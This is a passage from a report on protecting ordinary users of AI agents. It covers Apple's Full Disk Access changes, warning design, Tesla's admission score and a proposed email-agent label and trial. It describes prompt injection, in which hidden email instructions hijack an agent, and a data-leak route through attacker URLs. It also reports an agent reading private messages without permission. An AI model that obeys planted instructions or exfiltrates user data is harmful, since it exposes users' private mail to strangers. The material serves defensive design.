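| Separate account | Access to the user's own mail and contacts | Leaks of anything the user forwards |
| Isolated machine | Damage to files on the main computer | Damage through connected online accounts |
| Undo | Permanent loss of the user's files | Leaks and harm to other people |
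| Confirmation | An irreversible act that the user recognises as wrong | A dangerous act that looks routine |

Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these reduces accidents among ordinary users. The agencies rely on general security experience, and most of their advice is for organisations with technical staff. The case for limited permissions is strong even without a trial, because an agent without email access can't send a mistaken email as long as the limit holds. Confirmation has the weakest case because it depends on people paying attention.

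### Apple's change to Mac disk access

Apple has recently combined a tighter limit with a more specific warning. Full Disk Access is a Mac setting that lets an app read, change, delete and export all the user's files, including messages and emails, without asking. Apple meant it for software such as backup programs, but other developers ask for it too. In October 2026, Apple announced that it would add controls, partly because AI agents are becoming more capable and autonomous. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Heer thinks Apple was responding to a journalist's claim that Meta's Muse agent had read private messages without permission, though he finds the account of what happened confusing.

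The new controls appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 on November 16. According to Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, Apple now warns users who add an app to the Full Disk Access list that, if they continue, the Mac "will no longer be able to keep your data private and secure". The default button, "Choose Folders", limits the app to folders the user picks.

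The other route, described in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), is much longer. The user clicks "Bypass System Protections", then a separate red "OK" for each type of data at stake, then "Turn On Full Disk Access", and finally enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings". Apple made a similar change for apps that control other apps. A user can now let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

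This is far better than "use at your own risk" because Apple names the harm when the user is choosing and offers an alternative that may be good enough for many apps. The default button probably matters more than the row of red buttons, since nearly all Chrome users who clicked once to get past a warning also clicked a second time. Apple's extra clicks could work better than Chrome's because each one concerns a different kind of data, but Apple doesn't appear to have published any test of them.

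The safer route has problems too. An app can't specify which folders it needs or check which ones it can access, so its developer has to explain separately which folders to choose. Apple advises users who aren't sure to contact the developer. Tsai, who develops Mac software, also wants a read-only option. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need to change them, and read-only access would prevent it from deleting them by accident.

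*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple left existing permissions in force. That choice avoids breaking software that people rely on, but anyone who has already given an agent full access keeps the dangerous setting without seeing the new warning.

### When people switch protections off

The main objection to all these measures is that they annoy people, who then turn them off. Long before the new controls, some Mac users were responding to limits on an app's access by granting it full access. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), the simplest fix for problems with protected folders is usually to grant the app Full Disk Access, which can leave many apps with access they don't need. In *Tip*, a post on Apple's support forum, YousufOmar (2024) recommended the same fix for "annoying" requests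 to access data from other apps, though only for apps that people really trust.

These are anecdotes, but they fit how users of coding agents behave when they get tired of permission prompts. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* makes a similar point about workplaces, where staff often ignore a ban on new tools if they have no alternative. Sophos sells security services, but following this advice doesn't require buying them.

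A protection can be worthwhile even if many people remove it. As an invented example, suppose 4% of users have a serious accident with open settings and 1% do with restricted settings. But users annoyed by the restrictions turn off everything, including protections they would otherwise have kept, and 6% of them have an accident. The restricted default still prevents accidents overall unless more than 60% of users switch it off. If open settings caused accidents for only 2% of users, the limit would be 20%, and the share of users who switch off the default could easily be higher than that for some makers.

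Annoying users does the least harm when they are making a dangerous choice, as with Apple's long route to full access, and more harm when they are doing routine work. The new version of macOS shows a menu-bar reminder while one app is controlling another, and Pogorelec reports that early testers couldn't dismiss it. One called it "super annoying", especially for apps such as window managers. People who see the reminder all day for a harmless app probably won't notice when a hijacked agent sets it off.

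Makers could also set broad access to expire. The six agencies recommend expiry timers when one agent passes authority to another, and a timer could also work for a user who needs full access for one afternoon. That user would have to go through the longer process again next time, but a forgotten permission wouldn't last for years.

Heer also objects that a company that controls an operating system can use security to hold back competitors. He expects Apple to exempt its own assistant, Siri, from the requests that rival agents must make, though he doesn't think holding back competitors is Apple's motive. Still, people may have less reason to believe a warning if its author sells a competing product that doesn't carry one.

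### Warnings that adapt

A warning can stay rare if it appears only when it is most likely to help. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested warnings that depended on how much people trusted an AI system. Ordinary people answered 30 science questions, and doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI system and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

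In a preliminary study, doctors accepted 26% of an AI system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers then had the system add reasons why its advice might be wrong, but only after a user had rated it above 8. In those cases, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than in a group that never saw such reasons, and decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate.

Showing the reasons with every piece of advice helped less. When the system was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw reasons than if they never did. In a separate test on the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer also reduced mistakes.

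Each group had only 20 or 30 people. The researchers compared high-trust moments across groups, but the added reasons could have changed whose trust stayed high, so those moments may have come from different kinds of people in each group.

Using this method in an agent would be difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably estimate people's trust from their behaviour, so an agent's maker would have to keep asking users to rate their trust, which would be another interruption. Their participants also learned the right answer after every problem, whereas someone using an agent may never find out that it leaked a message.

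A maker can more easily match a warning to the risk of the action, roughly as automatic review of coding agents already does. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and an automatic check flags nine of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100.

| | Ask about everything | Ask only about flagged requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts the user sees | 10,000 | About 109 |
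| Dangerous requests among them | 10 | 9 |
| Share of prompts that are dangerous | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Time at eight seconds per prompt | 22 hours | 15 minutes |

A check that shows users only the requests it flags might miss one dangerous request in ten. The user would never see that one, but would have a realistic chance of reading the other prompts, and a good reason to. If users who saw every request would refuse one dangerous request in five, and users who saw only flagged requests would refuse half of the dangerous ones they saw, the second group would stop four or five of the ten instead of two. Nobody knows whether people would become that much more careful. An attacker could also get a dangerous action past the check by disguising it as a routine one.

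### Admission tests and waiting lists

A maker can limit access to people who seem careful, rather than warning everyone. Tesla tried this with its "Full Self-Driving Beta", which steered cars on city streets while the driver supervised. From September 2021, owners who had paid for the feature could ask to join, but Tesla first monitored their driving and scored its safety from 0 to 100.

Tesla calculated the score from forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely and forced Autopilot disengagements, in which the car shuts the system off because the driver has ignored repeated alerts. The formula combined these by multiplication to predict a collision rate. One forced disengagement raised the predicted rate by about 32% and lowered a perfect score to about 95.

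In October 2021, Tesla gave the beta to about 1,000 owners with scores of 100. George McGee, whose car had shut Autopilot off 23 times in three months before the Florida crash in 2019, would almost certainly not have qualified. Tesla then lowered the required score in steps, and in November 2022 it dropped the requirement for North American owners who had bought the feature.

Tesla's finance chief said in October 2021 that owners who used the score were 30% less likely to crash than those who didn't. This comparison can't show how much the score helped, because the people who signed up may already have been more careful, or may have driven unusually well for a few weeks to get the beta. It also doesn't show how they drove once they no longer needed a high score to get in.

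The score had other weaknesses. Some owners said they drove through yellow lights because braking hard would have lowered their score. Most of the score also measured how people drove by themselves. Only the forced disengagements came close to measuring what the beta required, which was watching a machine drive and taking over when it made a mistake.

Even careful drivers couldn't remove faults in the software. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the beta after American regulators found that it could behave unsafely at intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update.

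An admission test can also make a product more appealing. Owners boasted about their access to unfinished software by posting perfect scores online. Commodity theory predicts this, since people tend to value what is hard to get. A waiting list can have the same effect. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, people sold invitations on eBay.

If a test for an agent halved the share of users with dangerous set-ups but the publicity doubled the number of users, the same number of people would be in danger. A limit on the number of users prevents this as long as the maker keeps to it. It also gives the maker time to fix faults before many people run into them, which is the best argument for a waiting list.

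For an agent, a useful test would measure the skills people need to supervise it. Applicants could set up a practice mailbox, find a message with hidden instructions and cut off the agent's access. The maker could give those who failed the restricted version instead of turning them away. Passing would then carry less status, and fewer people would have a reason to cheat.

### A label for an agent that reads email

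Suppose an agent reads a user's email and drafts replies. Its present label is "Experimental. Use at your own risk." A better one would appear when the user connects a mailbox:

A protective warning for an email agent could read, "With full access, this agent could send your private email to a stranger. Anyone who writes to you can hide instructions in a message, and the agent sometimes follows them. If you choose one folder, the agent can't read your other mail. It can draft replies, but only you can send them." Below the warning, a large button would read "Choose one folder", and a small link would read "Let it read all my mail and send messages without asking".

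| Change | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Drop "experimental" | Users can't tell from the word whether the agent is slow or dangerous |
| Move "at your own risk" to the terms of use | It gives no safety instruction and may discourage valid claims |
| Name the stranger and the private email | People can picture the harm and judge whether it matters to them |
| Explain how it happens | Many people don't expect an outsider to turn a trusted product against them |
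| Write "sometimes follows", not "may follow" | "May" leaves more room to think that it won't happen |
| Offer one folder and drafts | The user can reduce the danger and still have a useful agent |
| Make the safer choice a large button | In the Chrome redesign, layout changed behaviour far more than wording |
| Describe full access plainly in the link | Users learn what they are granting, and a word like "dangerously" could sound like a boast |
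| Show it when the user connects a mailbox | The user can still refuse or limit access |

Some people won't read the new label because it is longer, so the button gives them the safer set-up if they click it. Many Chrome users likewise turned back without understanding why.

The maker also has to make the label true. The mail system should enforce the limit to one folder, because the agent can fail to follow an instruction. The maker must stop the agent from opening web addresses on its own. Otherwise a hijacked agent could leak a message without sending email, by putting the text into the address of a page the attacker controls and opening that page.

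Before using the label, the maker should ask readers what could happen and which choice prevents it. Chrome's designers wrote simple, specific text and still found that most people misunderstood the threat. In this label, the sentence about hidden instructions is most likely to confuse people.

Some people will still need full access, for example to search years of correspondence. For them, the maker could keep requiring confirmation for messages to addresses they have never written to. Such messages are much rarer than replies, and an attacker's address would usually be new to the user.

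### A trial of wording and defaults

To test whether the new label works, a maker could randomly assign new users to one of four groups. Half would see the old wording and half the new. Within each half, some users would find full access already selected, and others the one-folder option. The buttons would have the same size and position in all four groups, so that the trial could separate the effects of the wording and the default. The trial would also show whether the wording still matters when the default is the safe, one-folder option.

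The maker would need to define an unsafe set-up before the trial begins. A reasonable definition is an agent that can read the whole mailbox and can also send messages or open web pages without asking. Researchers would record:

- whether people finish the installation
- which settings they have on the first day and after a month
- whether anything goes wrong, such as a leaked message or deleted mail

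Comparing the groups' settings after a month would test the objection about annoyance. If restricted defaults only delay unsafe set-ups, the large first-day difference between the groups will have mostly disappeared by then.

Researchers should randomly assign people when they click "install" and count everyone assigned, including those who then give up, because comparing only the people who finish would bring back the selection effect. Unsafe set-ups are also probably far more common among people who click "install" than among all visitors to a download page, so the trial can be smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsafe set-ups from 25% to 20%, the trial would need about 1,090 users in each of four groups, or about 4,360 in all.

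These invented results show what the trial could reveal:

| Unsafe set-ups after a month | Full access selected | One folder selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old wording | 25% | 10% |
| New wording | 20% | 9% |

Here the default prevents many more unsafe set-ups than the wording does. The wording's benefit is five percentage points when the default is open and one point when it isn't. Detecting that four-point difference would take about 2,550 users per group, so 1,090 wouldn't be enough.

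Serious incidents are harder to count because they should be rare. If one user in 1,000 had a serious incident during the month, the study would need about 47,000 users per group to detect a drop by half. Researchers could instead send each participant a harmless test email with hidden instructions to forward a dummy message back to the researchers, then count how many agents did so. Participants would have to agree to security tests in advance without knowing when they would come, and people who agree may be more careful than most.

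A maker with a waiting list could run the trial at little extra cost by letting people in at random. It should also contact people who gave up during installation, because some of them may have installed a rival agent with fewer limits, and the maker would otherwise count them as safe.
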